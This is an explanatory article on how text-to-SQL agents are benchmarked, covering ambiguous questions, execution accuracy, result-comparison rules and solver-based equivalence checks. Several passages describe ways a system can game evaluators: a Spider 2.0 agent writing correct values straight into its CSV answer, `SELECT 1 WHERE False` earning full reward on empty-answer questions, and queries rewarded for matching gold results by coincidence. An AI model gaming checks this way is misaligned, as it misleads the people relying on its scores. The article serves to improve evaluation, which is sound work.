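# Evaluating Text-to-SQL Agents on Ambiguous Enterprise Questions

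## From a business question to a database query

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases. Companies keep their orders, payments and customer records in such databases, and many people who need answers from them cannot write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites an industry figure that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business intelligence tools, but only 21% feel confident working with data. Early text-to-SQL systems relied on hand-written grammars and templates. Current systems use large language models, and vendors such as Databricks and Snowflake build text-to-SQL into their data products.

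Developers usually evaluate such a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for which human annotators have written queries. The most common score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the annotators' query. This is a sensible test for a question like "How many orders came in during 2023?", because competent analysts would mostly agree on the answer. But managers also ask questions like "Who was our best customer last quarter?", on which competent analysts can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

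### Tables, schemas and queries

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property of it, such as the date. Here is the whole `orders` table of a very small invented company:

| order_id | customer | order_date | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acme | 2026-07-10 | paid | 500 |
| 2 | Acme | 2026-08-02 | refunded | 400 |
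| 3 | Birch | 2026-07-21 | paid | 300 |
| 4 | Birch | 2026-08-15 | paid | 300 |
| 5 | Birch | 2026-09-09 | paid | 100 |
| 6 | Cole | 2026-09-20 | paid | 600 |

The schema describes a database's tables, their columns and how they connect. This company's schema fits on one line: `orders(order_id, customer, order_date, status, amount)`. A larger firm would have more tables, perhaps one called `customers` with an address and an industry for each client, and its schema would record that the `customer` column in `orders` points to that table. A query can then join the two tables, which means matching the rows that share a value.

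A schema often leaves out information a query depends on. It gives the name and type (text) of a `status` column, but may not list its values. Someone who wants to exclude refunds has to look at the rows or read the documentation to learn that the company writes "refunded" and not "returned" or "R".

A SQL query describes the data the user wants, and the database software works out how to fetch it. The query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid'` takes the `orders` table, keeps the rows with the status "paid" and counts them, returning 5. The result of a query is itself a table, here with one row and one column.

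### One question, three queries

In October 2026 a manager at the company asks, "Who was our best customer last quarter?" By the calendar, last quarter ran from 1 July to 30 September, so all six orders fall inside it. What remains open is "best". If the best customer is the one who ordered the most by value, refunds or no refunds, the manager wants gross revenue:

```sql
SELECT customer
FROM orders
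WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The `WHERE` line keeps only the quarter's orders. `GROUP BY` groups them by customer, `ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC` totals each customer's orders and ranks the customers by total, largest first, and `LIMIT 1` keeps only the top customer. The query returns Acme, whose orders total 900.

Acme got 400 of that back, however. An accountant would probably leave the refunded order out, which takes one more condition:

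```sql
SELECT customer
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
  AND status <> 'refunded'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Now the answer is Birch, with 700. And a manager who is planning a loyalty scheme may care less about money than about how often a customer comes back. That calls for the number of orders:

```sql
SELECT customer
FROM orders
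WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This query also returns Birch, which placed three orders. The totals behind the three answers are as follows.

| Customer | Gross revenue | Revenue without refunds | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | **900** | 500 | 2 |
| Birch | 700 | **700** | **3** |
| Cole | 600 | 600 | 1 |

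Each query expresses one reading of the question, meaning a reasonable interpretation precise enough to write in SQL. Neither the manager's sentence nor the schema shows which reading to use.

### What a benchmark item contains

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, introduced BIRD, one of the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks. It has 12,751 items over 95 databases. An item consists of a question, a database to run queries on, usually some external knowledge, and a gold query, the reference SQL query that the annotators supply as the correct answer. Li and colleagues write the task as

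Y = f(Q, D, K | θ)

where Q is the question, D the database, K the external knowledge and Y the SQL query that the system produces. The function f is the system itself, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training has set. The gold query does not appear among the inputs, since the system must not see it during the test.

One BIRD question about a bank reads: "Among the weekly issuance accounts, how many have a loan of under 200000?" The gold query joins the loans table to the accounts table, keeps the loans below 200,000 and counts them. To find the weekly accounts, it filters the `frequency` column for the value `POPLATEK TYDNE`. Few English speakers would guess that value, so the item needs external knowledge, which consists of definitions and rules supplied with the question and the schema. This is often just a note on what a stored value means, but it can also be a formula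 or the definition of a financial indicator. Other benchmarks omit external knowledge, so their items consist of a question, a database and a gold query.

BIRD used a fairly careful procedure to produce its gold queries. One team of annotators wrote the questions and another wrote the SQL. Two people from the SQL team independently wrote a query for each question, and the organisers ran both. If the results differed, experts reviewed the queries with the annotators until they agreed. The experts then picked one query as gold, favouring the one that was closer to the question's meaning and ran faster. If a gold query returned no results, they adjusted the conditions in the question until it returned some.

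So the people who decide what a BIRD question means are usually not the people who asked it. This is mostly harmless, but one question in the benchmark asks for the titles of the five posts with the "highest popularity", and someone had to decide that popularity means views. The gold query sorts the posts by a column called `ViewCount`. An annotator who turned the manager's question into a benchmark item would have to make the same kind of decision and choose one of the three queries above as gold.

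### Single-shot systems, pipelines and agents

A single-shot system receives the question and schema once and returns one query without running anything. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as brittle on complex, real-world schemas.

A fixed pipeline follows a series of steps in an order its designers set in advance. Typically, it selects the relevant tables and columns, writes a query, and repairs the query if it fails. Each step can use the output of earlier steps, but *SQLConductor* (2026) points out that it cannot revise earlier choices.

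An agent is a language model that runs queries or other tools in steps and uses the results before it answers. Lu and colleagues describe a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, acts, observes the outcome, and repeats until it judges that it has the answer or runs out of turns.

*Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes a typical run for the question "How many superheroes have blue eyes?" The agent lists the tables in the database, fetches the columns and data types of those that look relevant, and may sample a few rows. Once it has enough information, it writes a query, passes it to a checker that corrects the syntax, and runs it. An agent like the one in *FlexSQL* (2026) can also explore the database again if a later error exposes a wrong assumption about the schema. The code, prompts and tools around the model form the agent's scaffold,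 and the same model can be used in very different scaffolds.

The difference would show in the `status` column of the `orders` table. A single-shot system that sees only column names has to guess how the company marks a refund, while an agent can check by sampling rows, and three or four may be enough. The table doesn't record what the manager means by "best", so neither system can find it there.

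Papers use the word "agent" more loosely than this. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, apply it to all 16 open-source systems they re-ran from BIRD's public ranking. Lu and colleagues count one of these, CHESS, as a pipeline. It has four components that its designers call agents, but they always run in the same order. The label "agent" therefore doesn't establish whether the model chooses its own next step, so this is worth checking.

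### From Wikipedia tables to company warehouses

Benchmarks have moved closer to the manager's situation over the years. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, with 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables; each query concerns a single table and does little more than filter, count or average. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) assembled 200 databases with several tables each, from 138 subject areas, and tested systems on databases that had not appeared in training. It deliberately excluded vague questions, such as one asking for the "most popular class" at a university, because popularity could mean the class's rating or its enrolment. BIRD (Li and colleagues) added larger and messier data, such as salaries stored as text with "US$" in front, and questions that need external knowledge. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned to company warehouses,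 which are very large databases on cloud services such as BigQuery and Snowflake. It reports an average of 744 columns per database, against 54 in BIRD, 27 in Spider and 6 in WikiSQL. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that names in such databases are also often ambiguous and the documentation incomplete or unreliable. In one form of Spider 2.0, the system gets the question, schema and documentation and must return a query; in the other, an agent works through a project's code and database. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the test a dialogue. The opening request is deliberately ambiguous, the system can question a user simulator (a language model that plays the user), and a follow-up request arrives only after the system has solved the opening one.

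### What people do with the scores

According to Jin and Zhu, practitioners use these benchmarks to choose a system to deploy, and researchers use them to see which techniques work. Much of this happens through leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by score. BIRD's leaderboard listed 100 methods in October 2025. Vendors also watch the rankings. In *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025), the Databricks Mosaic Research and Genie teams reported that their first submission had reached the top of BIRD's single-model category and announced that the method behind it would go into a Databricks product.

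Comparison with the gold query is also used to train models. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2017 for the query's conditions. "Older than 18 and male" and "male and older than 18" select the same people, but a model trained to copy the annotator's text is penalised for the harmless change of order. They instead ran the model's query and gave it a reward of +1 for a correct result, −1 for a wrong result and −2 for invalid SQL. The Databricks teams used much the same signal on a far larger model. They sampled several queries for each training question, ran them, and rewarded those whose results matched the gold query's. Dave and colleagues date the wider adoption of this kind of training to 2025 and find that many of the strongest systems on the public leaderboards use it.

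## Execution accuracy and the rules for comparing results

To compute execution accuracy, or EX, a short program called the evaluator runs the gold query and the system's query on the same database and checks whether the two results match. Li and colleagues define the score for BIRD as

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)

where N is the number of questions, Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, and V̂ₙ is the result of the system's query. The indicator function 1(V, V̂) equals 1 if V = V̂ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the matches. Suppose the annotators chose revenue without refunds as the gold reading of "Who was our best customer last quarter?" The gold query returns Birch. A system that ranks customers by gross revenue returns Acme and scores 0. A system that counts orders returns Birch and scores 1, although it measured something else. A query that fails to run scores 0.

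Li and colleagues require the two results to be "identical". Each result is a table, so an evaluator needs a rule for whether two tables count as identical when their rows are in a different order or one has an extra column. These rules differ between benchmarks, so the same pair of queries can score 1 under one evaluator and 0 under another.

### Why benchmarks stopped comparing query text

Comparing the queries themselves instead of their results would penalise harmless differences, the problem that Zhong and colleagues avoided in training. Such differences can go well beyond the order of two conditions. Here are two queries for the question "Which customers have placed an order of at least 400?"

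```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer
FROM orders
WHERE amount >= 400;
```

```sql
SELECT customer
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer
HAVING MAX(amount) >= 400;
```

The first query keeps the large orders and lists their customers, and `DISTINCT` removes repeated names. The second groups the orders by customer and keeps each customer whose largest order reaches 400. Both return Acme and Cole. They are also semantically equivalent, meaning they return the same result on every possible database with this schema. If the first is the gold query, comparing the queries as text marks the second wrong.

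As Yu and colleagues explain in Spider's code repository, the benchmark's original metric, exact matching, splits each query into its clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of conditions doesn't matter. It would still reject the second query above, which has no `WHERE` clause. Yu and colleagues accepted this weakness in 2018 because their models did not predict the values in conditions, such as the 400, so they could not report execution accuracy for them. In November 2020 they switched to a form of EX that runs the queries on several databases instead of one.

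### Sets, multisets, lists and subsets

Suppose a system writes the first query but forgets `DISTINCT`. Acme has two orders of at least 400, so its name now appears twice:

| Gold result | System's result |
|---|---|
| Acme | Acme |
| Cole | Acme |
| | Cole |

If the correct result lists two customers and the predicted result repeats one of them, BIRD's evaluator still gives the prediction a 1, because its Python test, `set(predicted) == set(gold)`, ignores repetition and order. A multiset comparison gives it a 0 because it counts how often each row occurs. Which score is fairer depends on how the result is used. The repeated row will hardly bother a manager who reads the list, but a script that counts the rows will report three customers instead of two.

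*AttestQL*, an open-source checker that appeared in September 2026, compares results under a stricter rule that keeps duplicates, respects row order where the gold query sorts, and distinguishes data types. Its developer applied this rule to 1,239 predictions that BIRD's evaluator had marked correct on Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and it rejected 164 of them (13.2%). Manual review found that 69 of these were wrong answers, 74 had repeated rows that a reader would forgive, and 21 failed only because of the rule on types. Neither rule is a safe default, since the set comparison accepted 69 wrong answers and the stricter rule rejected 95 harmless ones.

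Spider's newer evaluator compares results as multisets. In an adapted copy of the code that the GitHub user vejvarm (2024) published, the program deletes `DISTINCT` from both queries before running them, unless an option turns this off. A system is therefore not penalized for omitting the word. But the evaluator also reports a mismatch for the two equivalent queries above, because without `DISTINCT` the first returns Acme twice, while the second still returns it once.

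Row order matters when the user asks for a ranking. If the manager wants "our top three customers by gross revenue, in descending order", a system that sorts the wrong way returns this:

| Gold result | System's result |
|---|---|
| Acme | Cole |
| Birch | Birch |
| Cole | Acme |

Set and multiset comparisons both accept a ranking in reverse order. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes the same problem in BIRD's training questions, such as a request for the "top five products, by descending order" of quantity ordered. Zhu and Choi label such questions by hand and compare their results as lists, checking each cell against the cell in the same position. The code that vejvarm published instead checks order whenever the gold query contains `ORDER BY`. That usually works, but if an annotator sorted the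 rows out of habit, the check enforces an order that the question doesn't require.

Other questions leave the user indifferent between several answers. Suppose the manager asks for "any two customers" to interview, and the gold query simply stops after two rows:

| Gold result | System's result |
|---|---|
| Acme | Birch |
| Birch | Cole |

The system did what the manager asked, but it fails under set, multiset and list comparison. BIRD has similar questions, such as "Please list the titles of any two papers that Jundu has ...". Zhu and Choi rewrote the gold query to return all of Jundu's papers, and they accept a result if it has exactly two rows and those rows are a subset of the full list. Without the size condition, a single title or an empty result would also pass.

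### Columns, numbers, ties and empty results

Whether a query is marked correct can also depend on details that have little to do with its logic. In this table, each row is one question to the small company, and commas separate the columns of a result.

| Question | Gold result | System's result | Match if | No match if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was our best customer by revenue without refunds? | Birch | Birch, 700 | extra columns are allowed | the columns must be the same |
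| Can I have a report on that customer? | Birch, 700, 3 | Birch, 700 | only name and revenue count | every gold column must appear |
| Which customer placed the largest order, and for how much? | Cole, 600 | 600, Cole | columns may come in any order | column position counts |
| What was Birch's average order? | 233.3333 | 233.33 | two decimals count | four decimals count |
| Who placed the most orders in July? | Acme | Birch | any tied customer will do | only the gold row will do |
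| Which customers got a refund on a September order? | no rows | no rows | two empty results match | empty results earn no credit |

Columns are hard to compare because people rarely say which ones they want. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for "a list of customers", which a query could answer correctly with IDs, names or both. Most evaluators allow only one gold query, so two of these three answers fail if the columns must match. One question in BIRD asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap, and the gold query returns the driver's ID. Jin and Zhu point out that the question doesn't say whether to return a name or an ID, and their corrected version adds "Please specify the driver id." The company Defog instead wrote the alternatives into its gold queries, where `SELECT {id,user_name}` allows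 either column or both.

BIRD's evaluator requires columns to be in the same order, so it treats "Cole, 600" and "600, Cole" as different rows. Spider's evaluator tries different column orders until it finds a match, but both results must have the same number of columns.

Comparisons of numeric results need a tolerance, partly because systems round and partly because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In a test by AttestQL's developer, a reimplementation of BIRD's comparison disagreed with the official evaluator on only six of 4,482 predictions, but all six verdicts depended on one such sum rather than on the quality of the query.

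In July, Acme and Birch placed one order each. A gold query that sorts customers by number of orders and ends in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, with no sign of the tie. A system that picks the other customer or reports the tie fails. Zhu and Choi rewrote gold queries of this kind to return every tied row, which is more accurate but fails any system that names only one customer.

Empty results create a different danger, because an incorrect query can easily return no rows too. The company's only refund was on an August order, so the correct query for September returns no rows. A system that searches for the status "returned", which doesn't exist in this database, also gets no rows and scores 1. Zhu and Choi changed questions with empty answers before using them for training, since a model could otherwise get the full reward with `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which never returns any rows.

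Hassanzadeh and colleagues, mostly at IBM, find that existing evaluators differ in how they treat column sets, row order and empty results, which makes published scores hard to compare. Their open-source toolkit, Text2SQL-Eval, therefore computes several versions of EX. The baseline requires an exact match and respects `ORDER BY`. A second version counts only non-empty results, and a third also tolerates missing or extra columns. Another option puts the gold query's `SELECT` clause into the system's query, so that both return the same columns and only the remaining logic can differ. If a system scores much higher on the third version than on the second, many of its apparent errors concern the choice of columns. However, the third version can also accept a result that lacks the column the user wanted.

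Partial credit is another alternative to all-or-nothing scoring. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) averages three measures: the share of the system's columns that belong in the answer, the share of the gold columns that it found, and how close it came to the right number of rows. In the paper's example, a query that adds an unwanted surname column and omits a filter scores 0.5, 1 and 0.4, for an average of about 0.63, where EX would give 0. The paper uses this average as a training signal because a model that never gets a full match learns nothing when every score is 0. The average is less informative for judging a finished system, because 0.63 could mean a harmless extra column or a badly wrong total.

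### How Spider 2.0 checks answers

Spider 2.0 sets its comparison rules separately for each question. Lei and colleagues wanted questions that sound natural, and natural questions seldom list the columns of the answer. In the versions of the benchmark that ask for a SQL query, they keep the formula for EX but change the indicator, which equals 1 if the system's result contains every column of the gold result, even if it also contains other columns.

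Annotators can relax the rule further with two settings. `condition_cols` lists the gold columns that count, and `ignore_order` makes the evaluator ignore row order. For example, one question asks for "a detailed report on the year-to-date performance of the Magnificent 7 stocks". The gold table has several columns, but the evaluator checks only each stock's ticker symbol and its change since the start of the year. Annotators can also supply more than one gold table for a question.

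Lei and colleagues report that this approach greatly reduces false negatives (acceptable answers marked wrong) without adding false positives (wrong answers marked correct). They argue that the answers take so much computation that a system could hardly game the check. This is plausible for a long table of derived figures but less convincing for a question like the manager's. A query could return a single row with Acme in a column named `top_by_gross_revenue` and Birch in one named `top_without_refunds`. It would pass under the column rule whichever of the three readings the annotators had chosen. A manager might welcome such an answer, but the score would not show that the system had understood the question.

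As first published, the full benchmark also accepted text answers, and 162 of its 632 tasks had a string or a number as the answer. For string answers, the evaluator searches the agent's reply for the gold string. If the gold answer is "Acme", the wrong reply "Birch, ahead of Acme" would pass unless the annotator had put "Birch" on a list of forbidden strings. For numbers, the evaluator checks four decimal places unless the annotator sets a different precision.

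Since December 2024, Lei and colleagues have recommended that agents submit their final results as CSV files (plain-text tables) instead of SQL. The evaluator can then compare files without running the agent's query, but it also can't easily tell whether the agent used one. *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis by Emergence AI, which tested its own system on the benchmark, warns that an agent can write the correct values directly into its answer, and identifies one such case.

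Flexible columns are no help if the cells themselves have to follow an unstated format. In seven questions of Spider 2.0-Snow, the version that runs entirely on Snowflake, the gold query deletes quotation marks from the values. Jin and Zhu, who found these cases while auditing the 121 questions with public gold queries, note that the questions never mention this step. A system that leaves the data as it is gets every one of them wrong:

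| Gold result | System's result |
|---|---|
| Acme | "Acme" |

An evaluator that ignored quotation marks would accept both versions, and the requirement would have been fair if the question had stated it. Without either change, a system can pass only by guessing the format or having learned the benchmark's conventions. Seven of 121 questions is almost 6%, which is larger than the gap between many adjacent systems on a leaderboard.

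### What to report with a score

Two EX scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions, gold answers and comparison rule. Scores on the same benchmark may not meet this condition, because benchmarks and their evaluation code change. In September 2023 the BIRD team released a cleaned development set, and according to BIRD-bench, the benchmark's website, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% without any change to the model. In October 2025 Lei and colleagues fixed a fault in Spider 2.0's evaluation code and updated the affected leaderboard scores.

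The database software also affects the score, because each product has its own dialect of SQL. AttestQL's developer used BIRD's rule to score the same nine files of published predictions on two systems. Of 4,482 predictions, 1,239 (28%) passed on PostgreSQL and 1,650 (37%) passed on SQLite. If a database is still being updated, a report also needs the date of the test. Emergence AI examined 32 mismatches between its results and the gold answers in Spider 2.0-Snow and attributed 20 to data that had changed since the annotators saved the answers. In one case, the number of users had grown from 465 to 467. Emergence AI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its own errors, but it published a cause for each of the 32 mismatches.

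A usable report therefore gives:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions and any that the testers left out;
- the database software and the date or version of the data;
- the version of the evaluator, and how it treats row order, duplicates, columns, numerical tolerance, ties and empty results;
- what the system received besides the question and the schema, such as external knowledge or a list of the tables that the gold query uses.

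A reported accuracy score should also come with the system's queries and their results. AttestQL's developer could recalculate BIRD's scores under a different rule only because the BIRD team had published its prediction files.

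## When a wrong query returns the right result

Suppose the small company's annotators remove the ambiguity from the manager's question and ask, "Which customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, leaving out refunds?" A system that counts orders is now clearly wrong, but it still scores 1, a false positive, because its query and the gold query both return Birch. If the question instead asks who placed the most orders, a query that adds up revenue without refunds also passes as a false positive.

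One more row would expose them. Suppose Cole pays for a seventh order, worth 200, on 25 September 2026. The totals become:

| Customer | Gross revenue | Revenue without refunds | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | **900** | 500 | 2 |
| Birch | 700 | 700 | **3** |
| Cole | 800 | **800** | 2 |

Revenue without refunds now gives Cole, and the order count still gives Birch. An evaluator that ran both queries on this version of the table would reject the wrong one.

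A manager who asks only once, before order 7 comes in, gets the right name by luck and loses nothing. But if someone saves the query in a dashboard that runs every quarter, it will eventually name the wrong customer.

### One database or every database

Semantic equivalence requires two queries to agree on every possible database with the same schema:

q₁ ≡ q₂ if and only if q₁(w) = q₂(w) for every w in W

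where W is the set of all databases with that schema and q(w) is the result of running query q on database w. EX checks the equation for a single w, the database that comes with the benchmark. A query that is equivalent to the gold query passes on any database (ties aside, since the software may break them either way). As a test of equivalence, then, EX can only be too generous.

Comparing results can miss small errors in a query. For the question "Which customers have placed an order of at least 400?", the gold query keeps orders with `amount >= 400`. A query with `amount > 400` wrongly excludes orders of exactly 400, but on the original six orders it returns the same customers, Acme and Cole. Acme has an order of exactly 400, but it is still included because it also has one of 500.

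No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries (Ruiqi Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020, *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*). An evaluator can still improve on testing with a single database by running the queries on several, or by using a solver to search for one on which their results differ.

### Testing on several databases

Zhong and colleagues choose the databases before they see any system's queries. They start with the gold query and make many altered copies, which they call neighbours. Each neighbour changes one number, string, column or comparison operator, or drops one piece of the query. For the question about orders of at least 400, the neighbours would include `amount > 400`, `amount >= 401`, `amount >= 399` and a query with no condition at all. On the six orders, only the last of these returns a different result from the gold query, because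 it adds Birch to the list.

Next, the program fills the schema with random data that matches the column types. When a column refers to another table, the program draws its values from that table. Random amounts would almost never be 399 or 400, so the program also inserts the gold query's constants and values close to them. A database in which one customer's only order is for 399 and another's is for 400 distinguishes all three remaining neighbours from the gold query.

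The program then goes through the random databases one at a time and keeps a database only if the gold query and one of its neighbours return different results on it for the first time. The small set of databases it keeps is the distilled test suite. A system's query passes if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite. Spider switched to this multi-database form of EX.

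For Spider's development questions, Zhong and colleagues generated an average of 94 neighbours per gold query and tried 1,000 random databases per schema, which took about a week on 16 processors. A single database left 5% of the neighbours undetected. With 1,000, fewer than 1% remained, and some of those were equivalent to the gold query. For example, `COUNT(*) != 1` means the same as `COUNT(*) > 1` when every group has at least one row. Another neighbour went undetected because of a mistake in the gold query, which filtered for populations "between 160000 and 90000" and so returned nothing on any database.

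The 5% is a share of artificial errors, so it doesn't measure how often real systems' mistakes go undetected. Real mistakes can also be larger than one edit. To turn the query for revenue without refunds into the order count, a system has to drop the refund condition and replace `SUM(amount)` with `COUNT(*)`. The method relies on the assumption that databases which expose small errors also expose most large ones. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence for this when they applied their suites to 21 submissions to the Spider leaderboard and checked 100 predictions on which the suite and Spider's clause-by-clause metric disagreed. The suite was right every time, but this check could not reveal wrong queries that both metrics had accepted.

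Random data can differ greatly from a company's own. *SQLoom* (2026) instead starts from a sample of the real database, including the rows that the sampled rows refer to. Its generator duplicates rows under new IDs, moves values to the boundary of a condition, or adds rows to a linked table. It keeps the altered database if the schema's rules still hold and the two queries now return different results. Copying Cole's order 6 as order 7 would make the results differ here, since Cole would then have revenue of 1,200 from two orders.

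### Searching for a counterexample

A formal search doesn't depend on a lucky sample. *VeriEQL* (2024) introduced a tool that either finds a database on which two queries differ, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists up to a certain size. The tool checks bounded equivalence:

q₁ ≡ₖ q₂ if and only if q₁(w) = q₂(w) for every w in W with at most K rows per table

To compare the conditions `amount >= 400` and `amount > 400` with K = 1, the tool represents the table as a single order with an unknown amount, x. It encodes that the first query lists the customer if x ≥ 400 and the second if x > 400. It then adds the requirement that the two results differ and passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The only solution is x = 400, so the counterexample is a table with one order for exactly 400. If the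 formula had no solution, the queries would be equivalent on all tables of up to one row, and the tool could try two rows.

The smallest counterexample can differ from the one a person would think of. One refunded order is enough to distinguish the query for revenue excluding refunds from the order count, because the revenue query returns no rows and the count returns the customer. This proves the queries differ, but only because one of them excludes refunds. It doesn't show the difference between money and frequency that order 7 shows.

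*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turned this search into an evaluator for text-to-SQL. It extended VeriEQL to handle more operations on dates and strings and to compare results as sets, as BIRD does. For each prediction that passes BIRD's usual test, SpotIt searches for a counterexample database with one row per table, then two, and so on up to five. When it finds one, it runs both queries on that database in SQLite and counts the counterexample only if the results differ. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average.

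One SpotIt case concerns the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query and the system's query both return the birthday 28 August 1989. The database marks normal results as `-` or `+-`, and the gold query tries to exclude them with `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only `-`. SpotIt created a patient record with the value `+-`, which the gold query returned and the system's query correctly excluded.

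### Limits of the search

A search limited to five rows per table can miss differences that appear only with six. If one query lists customers with at least six orders and another lists those with at least seven, both return nothing on every table of five rows, and the tool finds no difference. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) notes that using a solver does not turn a finite check into a guarantee for databases of any size. Small databases still reveal many differences in practice. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit from one to seven rows for one system, they found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three.

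Unsupported SQL limits SpotIt more on company data than on BIRD. SpotIt cannot translate recursive queries or window functions, which rank rows or compare each row with its neighbours. It could analyse 94% to 97% of the predictions that had passed on BIRD, but on the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that use SQLite, it could analyse only 61% of OmniSQL's passing queries and 51% of GPT-5's. Even so, it found counterexamples for 16 of OmniSQL's 46 passing queries and 8 of GPT-5's 57. When SpotIt meets unsupported SQL or runs out of time, it still counts the prediction as a pass, so its scores can still be too high.

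The solver can also mispredict what the database software will do. One BIRD question asks who owns the most viewed post. VeriEQL built a table in which neither post had a view count and predicted that the two queries would return different names, but SQLite returned the same name for both queries. For each BIRD system, between 4% and 7% of the counterexamples failed when SpotIt ran the queries.

Other counterexamples survive that check but describe data the company could never have. Suppose the gold query uses `status <> 'refunded'` and the system writes `status = 'paid'`. A solver can show that these conditions differ by creating an order with the status "xyz", but they always select the same orders if the company uses only "paid" and "refunded". VeriEQL can apply rules such as unique IDs and permitted ranges of values, but someone has to supply them, and many schemas don't state them. *SpotIt+*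 (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts such rules from the example database. This makes the counterexamples more realistic, but a pattern in today's data may be an accident. If the company introduces the status "pending" next year, the two conditions will select different orders.

How strictly to judge equivalence depends on how the query will be used. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) distinguishes full equivalence from a weaker kind, in which two queries will most likely return the same results on the databases people actually use, and describes the weaker standard as acceptable for many consumer applications. Full equivalence is safer for a query that will run unattended for years. Before choosing a standard, developers can use the dashboard in *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) to see counterexamples and how disagreements change with set or multiset comparison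 and with rules about keys.

### How often accepted queries differ from the gold query

Zhu, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens while training the language model Kimi-K2.6 with rewards for matching the gold result. In a pilot run of 300 training steps, they checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, which found that between 28.8% and 38.4% of them (32.8% on average) were not equivalent to the gold query. The rate did not fall as the model improved. That makes sense, because a query that matches the result by coincidence gets the same reward as an equivalent one.

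Their example is a question about a customer's average order value. The gold query adds up the items in each order and averages the totals. The model's query averages the prices of individual items. For a single order with two items priced at 200 and 100, the gold query would return 300 and the model's query would return 150. The model's query still received the full reward because each of that customer's orders contained exactly one item.

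It would be wrong to subtract 32.8 points from a leaderboard score. The figure is a share of the queries that result matching had accepted:

refutation rate = accepted queries that VeriEQL refuted / all accepted queries

The 32.8% rate covers only attempts that match the gold result. If 600 of 1,000 attempts match, about 197 of them are refuted, and the 400 that failed are not counted. The attempts also come from a model in training, which tries each question many times. One question with uninformative data can therefore contribute a whole batch of refuted queries, whereas a leaderboard usually counts one answer per question.

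The checker could err in either direction. Zhu, Choi and colleagues limited its search to two rows per table and 30 seconds, so it could miss real differences. They also reduced every column to either an integer or text, and they describe no step in which the database software confirms each counterexample, as it does in SpotIt, so some of the refutations may be spurious. A refuted query still earned 0.8 of the reward instead of 1, so they did not rely completely on the verdict.

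SpotIt's results are closer to what a leaderboard measures. Klopfenstein and colleagues used it to check ten systems' predictions on BIRD's 1,533 development questions, and accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the system. These drops amount to 14% to 19% of accepted predictions, well below the comparable figure of 32.8%. The systems, questions and checker settings all differ, so the gap has no single explanation.

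A refutation does not always mean that the system was wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 refuted queries from the system with the highest EX score. The system was at fault in only 26% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%. For example, one question asks how many male patients with a certain disease did not stay in hospital, which one query answers by counting patients and the other by counting their examinations. In most of the remaining cases, the gold query was wrong. This system had lost 12.5 points under SpotIt, and if the sample is representative, only about three of those points were for its own mistakes. The sample is small, but it is a good reason not to treat every refuted query as a false positive, because a correct query that happens to match a faulty gold query deserves its score of 1.

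### Whether the rankings change

False positives can inflate every system's score without changing the order of the systems. Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested this in their audit of BIRD. After correcting a random sample of 100 questions, they found six for which a wrong query could return the same result as the corrected gold query, so they added rows to make the results differ. For the question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, they added an 11-minute lap. The database stores lap times as text, and "11:00.365" comes before "1:40.000" in alphabetical order. A query that sorts the times as text therefore misses the new slowest lap, while one that converts them to numbers finds it.

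They then scored 16 systems on the corrected questions with and without the extra rows. Eleven systems lost between one and three points, four stayed the same and one gained a point. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

This suggests only that, on these 100 questions, adding rows where the auditors had found the data too weak hardly affected the systems' ranking. But the change involved only six questions, and the systems' scores with the extra rows ranged from 52% to 81%, so the ranking was unlikely to change much. The test also provides little evidence about training, because a model can learn a bad habit from false rewards even if every other model would have received them too.

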